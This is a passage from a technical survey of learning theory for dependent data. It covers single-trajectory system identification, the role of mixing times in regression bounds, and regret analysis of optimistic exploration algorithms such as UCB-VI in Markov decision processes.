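where $d$ is the dimension and $C$ a universal constant. This holds for any block length $k$ such that $T/k$ is at least a constant times the quantity under the second root. Longer blocks give the noise more time to spread the state, which increases $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)$, but they leave fewer blocks. The noise variance doesn't appear in the bound at all, because doubling the noise also doubles the states. As $k$ grows in the scalar example with $a=0.99$, $\Gamma_k$ approaches $1/(1-a^2)\approx50$, so the bound has the same dependence on $a$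 as the standard error computed above.

The theorem establishes the rate, but its constants are far too loose to supply a practical margin. For $a=0.99$, $T=10{,}000$ and blocks of ten steps, the small-ball argument shows that the design term is at least 135 with probability 94%, while its mean is about 500,000. The error bound in the general regression theorem behind the result also has a factor of $90/p$, which is 600 for $p=3/20$.

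For scalar systems, Simchowitz and colleagues give a separate analysis that continues past $a=1$. With probability $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors, the error is

$$|\hat a-a|\asymp\begin{cases}\sqrt{\dfrac{(1-|a|)\log(1/\delta)}{T}}&\text{if }|a|\le1-\dfrac{c\log(1/\delta)}{T},\\[2ex]\dfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}&\text{if }1-\dfrac{c\log(1/\delta)}{T}<|a|\le1+\dfrac1T,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{|a|^T}&\text{if }|a|>1+\dfrac1T.\end{cases}$$

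Near $a=1$, halving the error takes twice as many steps, compared with four times as many for a stable system. In the unstable case, the state grows exponentially and soon becomes much larger than the noise, so the error shrinks roughly like $a^{-T}$. For $a=1.01$ and $T=10{,}000$, $a^{-T}$ is about $10^{-43}$, far below the rounding error in ordinary computation.

In higher dimensions, the direction that the noise excites least determines the worst-case error. If two separate coordinates have coefficients 0.99 and 0, the second coordinate has variance 1, and estimating its influence on the next state is as hard as with independent data. For systems that rotate the state and shrink it by a factor $\rho$ at each step, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, unless $\rho$ is within about $d/T$ of 1, no estimator can improve on least squares by more than logarithmic factors. When $\rho$ is that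 close to 1, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

Their general theorem doesn't cover unstable systems with several dimensions. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) credits Sarkar and Rakhlin with extending the single-trajectory bounds to unstable linear systems in 2019. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026) says it is well established that least squares achieves a near-optimal rate for stable and marginally stable systems.

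### Nonlinear functions

For general function classes, most analyses of a single trajectory assume mixing and use blocking. Blocking extracts only about one data point per mixing time, so the rates are typically worse than those for independent data by a factor of the mixing time (*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, 2025). *Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) removes this factor from the leading term for a large family of problems.

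They study responses of the form

$$Y_t=f_\star(X_t)+W_t,$$

where the input $X_t$ is predictable and the noise $W_t$ is a martingale difference sequence. Setting $Y_t=X_{t+1}$ turns this into a model of the system's own dynamics. The problem is realizable, which means that the true function $f_\star$ belongs to the class $\mathscr F$ that the learner searches. The learner picks the function $\hat f$ in the class with the smallest squared error on the data. Its excess risk is the mean squared difference between $\hat f$ and $f_\star$ on a fresh, independent trajectory.

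As in the linear case, the design must reveal any function that differs from $f_\star$. Let $g=f-f_\star$ be such a difference. It would be hard to detect if it were zero almost everywhere and large in a few places the trajectory seldom visits. Trajectory hypercontractivity limits this possibility by comparing fourth moments with second moments:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\|g(X_t)\|^4\Big]\le C\,\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\|g(X_t)\|^2\Big]\Big)^{\alpha},\qquad1\le\alpha\le2.$$

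Any class of functions bounded by $B$ satisfies the condition with $\alpha=1$ and $C=B^2$, so the condition adds a restriction only when $\alpha>1$. On a finite state space where each state always has probability at least $\underline\mu$, every class satisfies it with $\alpha=2$ and $C=1/\underline\mu$. The extreme case is a function that is 1 on the rarest state and 0 elsewhere. Its second and fourth moments both equal $\underline\mu$, so poor coverage makes $C$ large.

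A second quantity measures dependence. The dependency matrix $\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}$ has a row and a column for each time step. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros below, and for $i<j$ its entry is

$$\sqrt{2\,\sup_A\big\|\Pr(X_{j:T-1}\in\cdot\mid A)-\Pr(X_{j:T-1}\in\cdot)\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}},$$

where $A$ ranges over events up to time $i$ and $X_{j:T-1}$ is the trajectory from time $j$ onwards. The norm $\|\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is 1 for independent inputs and of order $T$ if the first input determines all the others.

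The main theorem bounds the expected excess risk by three terms:

$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f_\star\|^2\le\underbrace{8\,\mathbb E\,\mathsf M_T}_{\text{fit to noise}}+\underbrace{r^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{B^2\,|\mathscr F_r|\exp\Big(-\frac{T\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8C\,\|\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}\|^2}\Big)}_{\text{design failure}}.$$

The quantity $\mathsf M_T$ measures how closely the class can follow the noise:

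$$\mathsf M_T=\sup_g\frac1T\sum_t\Big[4\langle W_t,g(X_t)\rangle-\|g(X_t)\|^2\Big].$$

For a scalar linear function $g(x)=\theta x$, maximising over $\theta$ again gives the self-normalised ratio $(\sum_tW_tX_t)^2/\sum_tX_t^2$, multiplied by $4/T$. For noise with sub-Gaussian tails, Ziemann and Tu bound $\mathsf M_T$ using only the noise level and the size of the class, and their bound matches the one for independent inputs.

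The analyst chooses the resolution $r$. Functions closer than $r$ to $f_\star$ contribute at most $r^2$ to the risk, so only those further away need to be distinguishable from $f_\star$ on the sampled inputs. $\mathscr F_r$ is a finite cover of the functions at distance exactly $r$. Covering these is enough if shrinking any function in the class towards $f_\star$ gives another function in the class. The last term bounds the contribution to the risk from the rare event that one of the distant functions cannot be distinguished from $f_\star$ on the sampled inputs.

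With $\alpha=2$, the exponent doesn't contain $r$, so one can choose $r^2$ slightly below the rate for independent data, and the design term becomes exponentially small once $T$ is well above $C\|\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}\|^2$. Dependence therefore affects only the burn-in. With $\alpha=1$, the exponent contains $Tr^2/\|\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}\|^2$, so keeping the design term small requires $r^2$ of order at least $\|\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}\|^2/T$, and dependence affects the leading term.

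The burn-in can be long. For the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01, $C=2$ and $\|\Gamma_{\mathrm{dep}}\|^2$ is about 9,900, so the exponent is roughly $-T/158{,}000$. The last term falls below $1/T$ only after more than two million steps, even though the chain's mixing time is 35. For a scalar linear system with coefficient 0.99, the burn-in is $1/(1-0.99)^4=10^8$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Simchowitz and colleagues' result for the same system starts to apply at around $1/(1-0.99)=100$ steps, again ignoring constants. Ziemann and Tu's theorem also excludes the random walk, because it requires some mixing, though the mixing can be slower than exponential.

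Their simulation suggests that the effect doesn't depend on these pessimistic thresholds. They generated trajectories in 25 dimensions by repeatedly multiplying the state by a matrix, halving the negative coordinates of the result, and adding noise. About half of the matrix's eigenvalues were equal to $\rho$ and the rest to $\rho/3$, with $\rho$ set to 0.9 or 0.99. For comparison, they drew each input from a separate run of the system, so that the inputs had the same distribution at each time step but were independent. They fitted both kinds of data by least squares, with 20 training datasets for each setting. As $T$ grew, the excess risk from a single trajectory approached the excess risk from independent inputs, more slowly for $\rho=0.99$.

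### What no algorithm can avoid

Lower bounds show which parts of these bounds are unavoidable and which come from the proof. Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, study linear regression on inputs from a Markov chain with mixing time at most $\tau$. The inputs have length at most 1, and their mean square in every direction is at least $1/\kappa$. Up to logarithmic factors and a start-up error, the best possible excess risk under independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sigma^2d/T$, which does not depend on the mixing time.

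The mixing time does appear in the start-up error, which remains even without noise. The proof uses a chain in which one of the coefficients can be learned only from visits to a rare state. Suppose the chain spends 10% of its time in that state, in visits that last 50 steps on average. The chance of not having seen the state after 1,000 observations is then about 10%, compared with about $10^{-46}$ for independent draws. In general, the start-up error decays no faster than roughly $e^{-T/(\kappa\tau)}$, compared with $e^{-T/\kappa}$ for independent inputs. The burn-in must therefore depend to some extent on the mixing time.

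Reaching the better rate also requires the right algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts its estimate slightly after each observation and then discards the observation. Bresler and colleagues show that SGD with a constant step size can have an error of order $\tau\sigma^2d/T$ under independent noise, even when it averages its later estimates. For example, suppose each state has its own coefficient. While the chain stays in one state, SGD repeatedly updates that state's coefficient, and the latest noise terms influence it most. After the chain leaves, the coefficient doesn't change until the next visit, so the average counts the same noisy value many times. Running many copies of SGD on interleaved observations, so that each copy uses inputs far apart in time, and averaging the results restores the rate $\sigma^2d/T$.

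Ordinary SGD can also match the independent-data rate under different assumptions. In *SGD with Dependent Data*, Shen, Zhang and Zhou (2026) prove that, with suitable step sizes, its squared error is of order $d/t$ after $t$ steps, without assuming stationarity or mixing. They assume that the noise is a martingale difference sequence and that, given the past, each new input has mean zero and varies by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The spread of the inputs may still depend on the past, but the autoregression above doesn't meet these assumptions because its expected next input is $aX_t$ rather than zero.

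### When the class is wrong

In the agnostic case, the true regression function may lie outside the class, and the learner looks for the best approximation within it. For example, suppose the input is $+1$ in state 1 of the two-state chain and $-1$ in state 0, the response is always 1, and the learner fits $Y=wX$. No line through the origin fits both states, and since the chain spends equal time in each, the best coefficient is $w_\star=0$.

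Since $X_t^2=1$, the design term is exactly $T$ and can't cause any trouble. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat w=\frac1T\sum_tX_tY_t=\frac1T\sum_tX_t,$$

which is twice the observed share of time in state 1, minus 1. The regression has turned into the share question. After 10,000 steps the standard error is 0.10, compared with 0.010 for independent inputs. The residual $W_t=Y_t-w_\star X_t$ is always 1, so the noise term adds up $W_tX_t=X_t$. As in the share question, these terms are not martingale differences.

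If the learner adds an intercept while the trajectory and responses stay the same, the class now contains the true function, which is the constant 1. After the chain has switched once, least squares finds this function exactly.

Bresler and colleagues prove that the loss in the agnostic case is unavoidable in general. For every algorithm there is a chain with mixing time at most $\tau$ for which the excess risk is at least of order

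$$\frac{\tau\sigma^2d}{T},$$

once $T$ is large enough. Here $\sigma^2$ is the mean square of a single residual under the stationary distribution. An algorithm that keeps only one observation in every $\tau\log T$ or so, and runs SGD on those, achieves this rate up to logarithms.

The proof extends the example above to $d$ dimensions, with states at plus and minus each unit vector. In one dimension, it compares two chains. The first leaves both states with probability 0.01. The second leaves the state $+1$ with probability 0.011 instead, so it spends slightly less time there and its best coefficient is about $-0.048$ instead of 0. The two chains can be coupled, meaning run together while each keeps its own distribution, so that their entire trajectories over 10,000 steps are identical with probability at least 65%. The responses are always 1, so the datasets are then identical and any algorithm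 must return the same estimate for both. That estimate differs from at least one of the two best coefficients by 0.024 or more.

The same comparison gives the general rate. If the chain leaves a state with probability $\epsilon$, a trajectory of length $T$ can't reliably reveal a change in $\epsilon$ smaller than about $\sqrt{\epsilon d/T}$. A change of size $\delta$ moves the best coefficient by about $\delta/(2\epsilon)$, so the squared error is of order $d/(\epsilon T)$, where $1/\epsilon$ is proportional to the mixing time. As in the share question, the target depends on the ratio of two small probabilities.

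*Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) applies a similar argument to learning a velocity field that carries one random process into another. It constructs two models, with mixing times of the same order, that no estimator can reliably distinguish using a short trajectory. The number of transitions the learner needs must therefore grow with the mixing time.

### What the leading variance contains

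Some later results appear to contradict the agnostic lower bound. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, prove a bound for linear regression, without assuming realizability, whose leading term is not inflated by mixing times. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, extend this to many nonlinear classes. For a class with $d$ parameters, their leading term is of order

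$$V\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{T}.$$

The contradiction disappears once one looks at the definition of $V$. It is essentially the largest value, over functions $g$ that are differences between a candidate and the best approximation, of

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}\sum_t\Big\langle W_t,\frac{g(X_t)}{\|g\|}\Big\rangle\Big).$$

$V$ is the variance of a sum over time, so it includes every covariance between different time steps, while the $\sigma^2$ in the lower bound is the variance of a single residual. In the example with constant response 1, $\sigma^2=1$ but $V$ is about 99, the same factor as in the share question. The mixing time does not appear in the formula because $V$ already includes its effect. For classes with unbounded functions, a slightly higher moment replaces the variance.

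If the noise is a martingale difference sequence, the covariances vanish. For linear regression with bounded noise and inputs, Ziemann and colleagues show that $V$ then reduces to the variance of a single noise term, which gives the same rate as for independent data.

The definition is most useful between these extremes. Let the response be $m+\xi_t$, where $m$ is a constant and $\xi_t$ is independent noise with variance 1, and again fit a line through the origin. The independent noise contributes 1 to $V$ and the misfit contributes $99m^2$. Multiplying the whole residual variance by 99 would be far too cautious when the misfit is small:

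| $m$ | Variance of one residual | $V$ | Standard error of $\hat w$, $T=10{,}000$ | Standard error with all variance multiplied by 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.0 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

$V$ can also be smaller than the variance of one residual. With a constant response of 1 and the chain that switches with probability 0.99, $V$ is about 1/99, the same as for the share. In general, $V$ is the limiting variance in the central limit theorem, so no smaller value is possible for a fixed $g$.

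The proofs combine blocking with a Bernstein-type inequality, as in the bounds for averages. The hard part is making the argument hold for all functions in the class at once. The 2023 paper does this for linear functions. The 2024 paper requires that functions with a small mean square also have controlled tails, which serves a similar purpose to hypercontractivity. The class must also be convex or contain the true function.

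Mixing still determines the burn-in. For the two-state chain with inputs $\pm1$, independent noise $\pm1$, a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, the shortest block that Ziemann and colleagues allow is about 490 steps. Their condition for linear regression then requires about a million steps times an unspecified constant. For classes of smooth functions, the burn-in can grow exponentially with the input dimension unless the functions are smooth enough.

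These results also assume that the learner finds the least-squares fit. With neural networks, or with systems that switch between hidden modes, it often has to use a heuristic instead. *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the prediction error of every model in the class at once, so the guarantee holds for whichever model the heuristic returns. The paper tests its bounds on 200,000 observations of an autoregression with coefficient 0.5. Blocking leaves an effective sample size of 5,882 and adds a margin of 3.31 to a training error of 0.98. A second bound uses single observations 17 steps apart, which doubles the effective sample size and reduces the margin to 0.63. The least-squares estimate in this system has an expected excess risk of about 0.000005, but that figure doesn't include uncertainty about the noise level,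 which the uniform bounds also have to cover.

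## Exploration with changing policies

An agent that explores changes its policy as it learns, so no single Markov chain describes its trajectory. Suppose that in each of two states, action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and action $b$ leads there with probability 0.1. If the agent always takes the same action, the chain mixes in one step. If the agent instead tries $a$ once, then commits to $a$ if it landed in state 1 and to $b$ if it didn't, the expected share of time in state 1 is 0.82, but over any long run the actual share is near 0.9 or 0.1. Paulin's inequality with a mixing time of 1 would wrongly place the share within 0.041 of 0.82 after 10,000 steps.

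Estimates of the transition probabilities don't have this problem, because their errors are still martingale differences. Proofs about exploration therefore use transition noise and visit counts, and avoid stationary distributions where possible.

### An optimistic algorithm

The simplest setting has episodes. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, after which the agent starts afresh, so no mistake can cost more than $H$. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, the agent knows the rewards, and the transition probabilities $P_h$ may differ from one step $h$ to the next. $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode, and $V_h^*(s)$ is its largest possible value. If the agent uses policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, its regret over $K$ episodes is

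$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[V_1^*(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\Big],$$

the total expected reward it lost by not knowing the best policy from the beginning.

Azar, Osband and Munos introduced an algorithm called UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) in 2017. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, every action starts with an estimated value of $H$, the highest possible. Each episode then has four steps:

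1. In every state, choose the action with the highest estimated value, and follow this policy for the whole episode.
2. Update $N_h(s,a)$, the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and the number of those visits that led to each next state.
3. Estimate $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ by the fraction $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ of those visits that led to $s'$.
4. Work backwards from the last step, computing

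$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')+b_h(s,a),\;H\Big\},\qquad V_h(s)=\max_aQ_h(s,a).$$

The term $b_h(s,a)$ is a bonus for uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality suggests a bonus of about $H/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$, times a logarithmic factor. With $H=10$, and ignoring the logarithmic factor, the bonus is 1 after 100 visits and 0.5 after 400. An action can therefore score highly either because it has led to high rewards or because the agent has seldom tried it.

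The bonus makes the estimates optimistic, meaning that with high probability they are never below the true optimal values. The proof goes backwards through the episode. Write $PV$ for the expected value of $V$ at the next state, and suppose that $V_{h+1}\ge V_{h+1}^*$. Then

$$r_h+\hat P_hV_{h+1}+b_h\;\ge\;r_h+\hat P_hV^*_{h+1}+b_h\;\ge\;r_h+P_hV^*_{h+1}.$$

The first inequality holds because probabilities are never negative. The second requires the bonus to cover the estimation error only for $V^*_{h+1}$. This function is fixed, so ordinary concentration is enough even though the agent fitted $V_{h+1}$ to the same data.

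### Splitting the regret

Let $V_h^k$ be the estimate that the agent uses in episode $k$. Optimism allows the proof to replace the unknown $V_1^*$ in the regret by $V_1^k$. This helps because $V_1^k$ and $V_1^{\pi^k}$ refer to the same actions, the ones the agent actually takes. Along the trajectory of episode $k$, the update rule gives

$$V_h^k(s_h)\le r_h+b_h+(\hat P_h-P_h)V_{h+1}^k+\big[P_hV_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1})\big]+V_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}).$$

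The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later. Applying the inequality $H$ times and adding up all the episodes bounds the regret by four sums:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}b_h}_{\text{bonuses}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}(\hat P_h-P_h)V_{h+1}^k}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}\big[P_hV_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1})\big]}_{\text{transition noise}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\Big[\sum_hr_h-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\Big]}_{\text{luck in the rewards}}.$$

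The agent computes $V^k$ and $\pi^k$ before episode $k$ begins, so the last two sums are martingales. In long runs they are of order $H\sqrt K$, regardless of the number of states or actions. The loss from exploring is in the first two sums.

### Adding up the bonuses

Each visit to a state-action pair reduces its next bonus. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ a total of $n$ times, the factors $1/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$ add up to at most

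$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac1{\sqrt i}\le2\sqrt n,$$

where the first visit counts as 1. There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and the agent makes $KH$ visits in total. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most $\sqrt{SAH\cdot KH}$. With bonuses of $H/\sqrt n$, the total is at most $2H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, up to logarithms.

This argument needs no assumption about coverage. The sums run over the trajectory, so uncertainty about a state adds to the regret bound only when the agent visits that state. A state that turns up once in a million episodes can add at most $H$ to the regret each time it appears, and an unreachable state adds nothing. In contrast, the bound for estimating every row of a transition matrix contained $1/\mu_{\min}$, because the learner had to see even the rarest state often enough. The agent here may finish with a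 poor model of rare states, and low regret doesn't guarantee good behaviour if someone later starts it in one of them.

A bonus that uses the variance saves a factor of $\sqrt H$. It has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\hat P}(V_{h+1})}{N_h(s,a)}}+\frac{H}{N_h(s,a)},$$

again ignoring logarithms and constants. (The bonus now depends on $V_{h+1}$ as well, so Chen and colleagues have to choose its constants such that raising $V_{h+1}$ never lowers the estimate.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the main part of the total is at most

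$$\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac1{N_h}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\operatorname{Var}(V_{h+1})}.$$

The first sum is at most $2SAH\log_2K$, by the same counting. In the second sum, for a fixed policy, the deviations of $V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})$ from its conditional mean are martingale differences that add up to the episode's total reward minus its expected value. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Bounding each variance separately, by a term of order $H^2$, would give order $H^3$ per episode. With the $H^2$ bound, the bonuses total about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

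With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, this is about 224,000, or 0.22 per episode. The maximum total reward per episode is 10. The simpler bonus gives 0.71 per episode before its factor of 2. Both figures omit constants and logarithms.

### Model error and the fitted value function

The model error is harder to bound, because the agent fitted both $\hat P_h$ and $V_{h+1}^k$ to past data. The original analysis uses the split into $V_{h+1}^*$ and a shrinking difference described earlier. For the difference, it controls the estimated probability of each next state separately, which costs an extra factor of $\sqrt S$. The final bound is

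$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\lesssim\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3$$

up to logarithms. The first term dominates only after about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, or five million in the example.

A variant called MVP (monotonic value propagation) removes this burn-in by using the order of the steps. The estimate $\hat P_h$ uses only transitions at step $h$, while $V_{h+1}$ uses only transitions at later steps, so the two would be independent if all the visit counts were fixed in advance. A proof can therefore take a union bound over the possible histories of visit counts instead of covering the possible value functions. But UCB-VI updates its model after every episode, so there can be as many as $(SA)^{HK}$ histories, and the logarithm of this number grows linearly in $K$.

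MVP instead updates the estimate for a state, action and step only when its visit count reaches a power of two, and then uses only the visits since the previous update. That happens about $\log_2K$ times for each combination. The number of relevant histories falls to at most

$$(4SAHK)^{SAH\log_2K+1}.$$

In the example, the logarithm of the number of histories drops from about 39 million to about 213,000. The smaller figure is still large, but the proof applies the union bound to the summed error over all $SAH$ combinations at once. A logarithm of order $SAH$ then raises the model error only to about $\sqrt{SAH\cdot KH^2}$, which is the same order as the bonuses. The regret is therefore at most of order

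$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\;HK\big\}$$

for every $K$, up to logarithms. The second expression is the trivial bound, and the first becomes smaller after $SAH$ episodes, or 500 in the example. Chen and colleagues credit this result to two papers by Zhang and colleagues from 2024 and 2025. They add that nobody has shown that UCB-VI really needs its long burn-in, which may come from the proof.

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, an efficient learner would pool its data across steps, so $\hat P$ and $V_{h+1}$ would no longer be computed from separate data. Whether an algorithm can avoid the burn-in in that setting is an open problem, according to Chen and colleagues.

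### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can do better than this by more than logarithmic factors. An environment with two states shows why. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, while state 0 gives no reward and can't be left. In state 1, every action leads to state 0 with probability $1/H$, except that at each step one unknown action does so with probability $1/H - \varepsilon/H^2$. For $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.09.

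Telling the two probabilities apart takes on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trials for each action, or $AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in total. Until then the agent often chooses wrongly. Each wrong choice raises the chance of losing the rest of the episode by about $\varepsilon/H^2$, and the rest of the episode is worth about $H$, so the agent loses about $\varepsilon$ per episode. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{AH^3/K}$, the agent cannot reliably identify the better actions within $K$ episodes, and its total loss is of order $\sqrt{AH^3K}$. If each episode starts in one of $S/2$ copies of this environment, chosen at random, the agent must learn each copy separately, and the loss rises to order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

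Low regret also yields a good policy. Picking one of the agent's $K$ policies at random gives an expected shortfall equal to the average regret, so about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to reduce it to $\varepsilon$. Each episode has $H$ transitions, so the total is about $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. A learner with a simulator needs the same number up to logarithmic factors, even though it can sample any state.

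### When the rewards change too

UCB-VI can reuse data from old policies because the data serve only to estimate transition probabilities, which don't depend on the policy. The total reward after an action, however, depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, so an algorithm that learns directly from these totals mixes the results of different policies.

*Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when an adversary may set different costs for every episode. The algorithm keeps the action probabilities in each state fixed for a block of episodes, with longer blocks for states that the agent visits less often. It estimates the cost of an action by adding up the costs that followed it and dividing by the action's probability and by the number of visits to the state in that block.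 This estimate would be almost unbiased if the policy in all other states stayed fixed during the block. The policy does change in other states, but each update multiplies the action probabilities by factors close to 1, so the bias is a small fraction of the cost being estimated.

The regret is of order $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAK}$ up to logarithmic factors, while the lower bound is $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Here $S$ counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so this lower bound agrees with the earlier one.

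### Linear features

If there are too many states to count, the agent can share information between them through $d$ known features. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. The matrix $A_t$ from the self-normalised bound then takes the place of the visit counts, with a separate matrix for each step of the episode. The bonus becomes

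$$\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top A_t^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ is the radius of the confidence region. When each state-action pair has its own feature, this is just $\beta/\sqrt{1+N}$. The counting argument carries over as well. Each new observation multiplies the determinant of $A_t$ by $1+\phi^\top A_t^{-1}\phi$, so the squared bonuses, without $\beta^2$ and capped at 1, add up to at most $2\log(\det A_K/\det A_0)$ for each step. This grows like $d\log K$, however many states there are.

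Fitted value functions are harder to handle here because the coefficients the regression estimates depend on $V_{h+1}$. In the related linear mixture model, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known models, with unknown weights. These weights do not depend on $V_{h+1}$, so the self-normalised bound applies without a cover.

For linear Markov decision processes, the first efficient algorithm of this kind, from 2020, had regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* improves this to

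$$d\sqrt{H\cdot\mathrm{Var}_K}+d^5H^4$$

up to logarithms. $\mathrm{Var}_K$ adds up the variances of the next state's value along the agent's trajectory, using either the optimal value function or those of the agent's own policies, whichever gives the smaller total. It is at most of order $H^2K$, so the leading term is never worse than $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which matches the lower bound. In a deterministic environment it is zero, and the regret hardly grows with $K$.

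For $d=H=10$, though, the second term equals a billion, which is more than the agent could lose in its first 100 million episodes. The leading term dominates only after about $10^{13}$ episodes in the worst case. The bound for an earlier algorithm, from 2023, has $d^7H^8$ in place of $d^5H^4$, so its leading term dominates only after $10^{25}$ episodes.

### Without resets

Many tasks have no episodes. The agent's regret after $T$ steps is then $T\rho^*-\sum_tr_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the best long-run average reward per step. A mistake can lose much more reward than in an episodic task, because no reset returns the agent to a good state.

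The diameter $D$ limits this loss. It is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. In 2010, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved that their algorithm UCRL2 has regret of order at most $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

The diameter does not depend on the rewards, so it can be large even when the agent's state makes no difference to how much reward it collects. The bias function of a policy with average reward $\rho$ takes the rewards into account, since it is the solution $u$ of the Poisson equation for the policy's rewards. The difference $u(s)-u(s')$ is the total extra reward, over the long run, from starting in $s$ instead of $s'$. The span of $u$ is its largest value minus its smallest.

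Each increment of the martingale that the Poisson equation produces is the difference between $u(s_{t+1})$ and its conditional mean, so it can't exceed the span, and neither can the remainder $u(s_0)-u(s_T)$. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, combine this with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

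$$\Big|\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t)-T\rho\Big|\le M\sqrt{2T\log\frac2\delta}+\mathrm{span}(u),$$

where $M\le\mathrm{span}(u)$ is the largest possible increment. The mixing time appears nowhere. The same bound shows that it makes little difference whether one compares the agent with $T\rho^*$ or with what the optimal policy would actually have earned in the same run, since the two differ by at most order $\sqrt T$.

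For an optimal policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most $D$, because the agent can get from a worse state to a better one within $D$ steps on average and loses at most 1 per step. The inequality can fail for other policies, although Sayedana and colleagues state it for every policy that has a well-defined bias function, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. For example, suppose a two-state chain switches with probability 0.01 and gives a reward of 1 in state 1. Adding an action that always switches reduces the diameter to 1, but a policy that never uses this action still has a span of 50. With the diameter in place of the span, the 95% margin for that policy's average reward after 10,000 steps would be 0.027, about half the true standard error of 0.050. Their bound in terms of the policy's own span is unaffected.

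### A slow chain with a small span

For example, a robot might work in one of two warehouses. At each step a parcel is waiting with probability one half, independently of the past, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering it. With probability one in a million per step, the robot's owner moves it to the other warehouse. The mixing time is about 350,000 steps and the diameter about a million. But rewards work the same way in both warehouses, so the slow switching doesn't affect them, as with the coin tosses alongside the two-state chain. The span is 1, the value of a waiting parcel, and the largest martingale increment is one half.

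For an average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, Sayedana and colleagues' bound gives a 95% margin of 0.014 after 10,000 steps, while Paulin's general bound gives a margin of 24.

The mixing time, the diameter and the span can differ in other ways too:

| Environment | Mixing time | Diameter | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states that alternate, one paying 1 | never mixes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fresh random state each step, one state with probability $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1,000,000 | at most 1 |
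| Two warehouses with equal pay | 350,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Two warehouses paying 0.5 and 0.6 per step on average | 350,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

In the last row, slow switching does matter for the rewards, and the span reflects this.

Under an optimal policy, the variances of $u(s_{t+1})$ sum to at most about $2\,\mathrm{span}(u)\,T$. Using this bound in the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the episodic proof suggests regret of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{span}(u)\,SAT}$. In 2024, Boone and Zhang published a computationally tractable algorithm with regret of this order, up to logarithmic factors.

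### Ortner's mixing-time bound

Ortner's algorithm treats each policy as one arm of a bandit. At the start of a phase, it assembles a path for every policy from stored transitions, as described earlier, and continues each path until it reaches a state where the required transitions have run out. It then adds a bonus to the path's average reward,

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}\log(16tT/\delta)}{n}},$$

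where $n$ is the length of the path and $t$ the current time step. The agent plays the policy with the highest total for another $n$ steps, or for $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ steps if that is longer.

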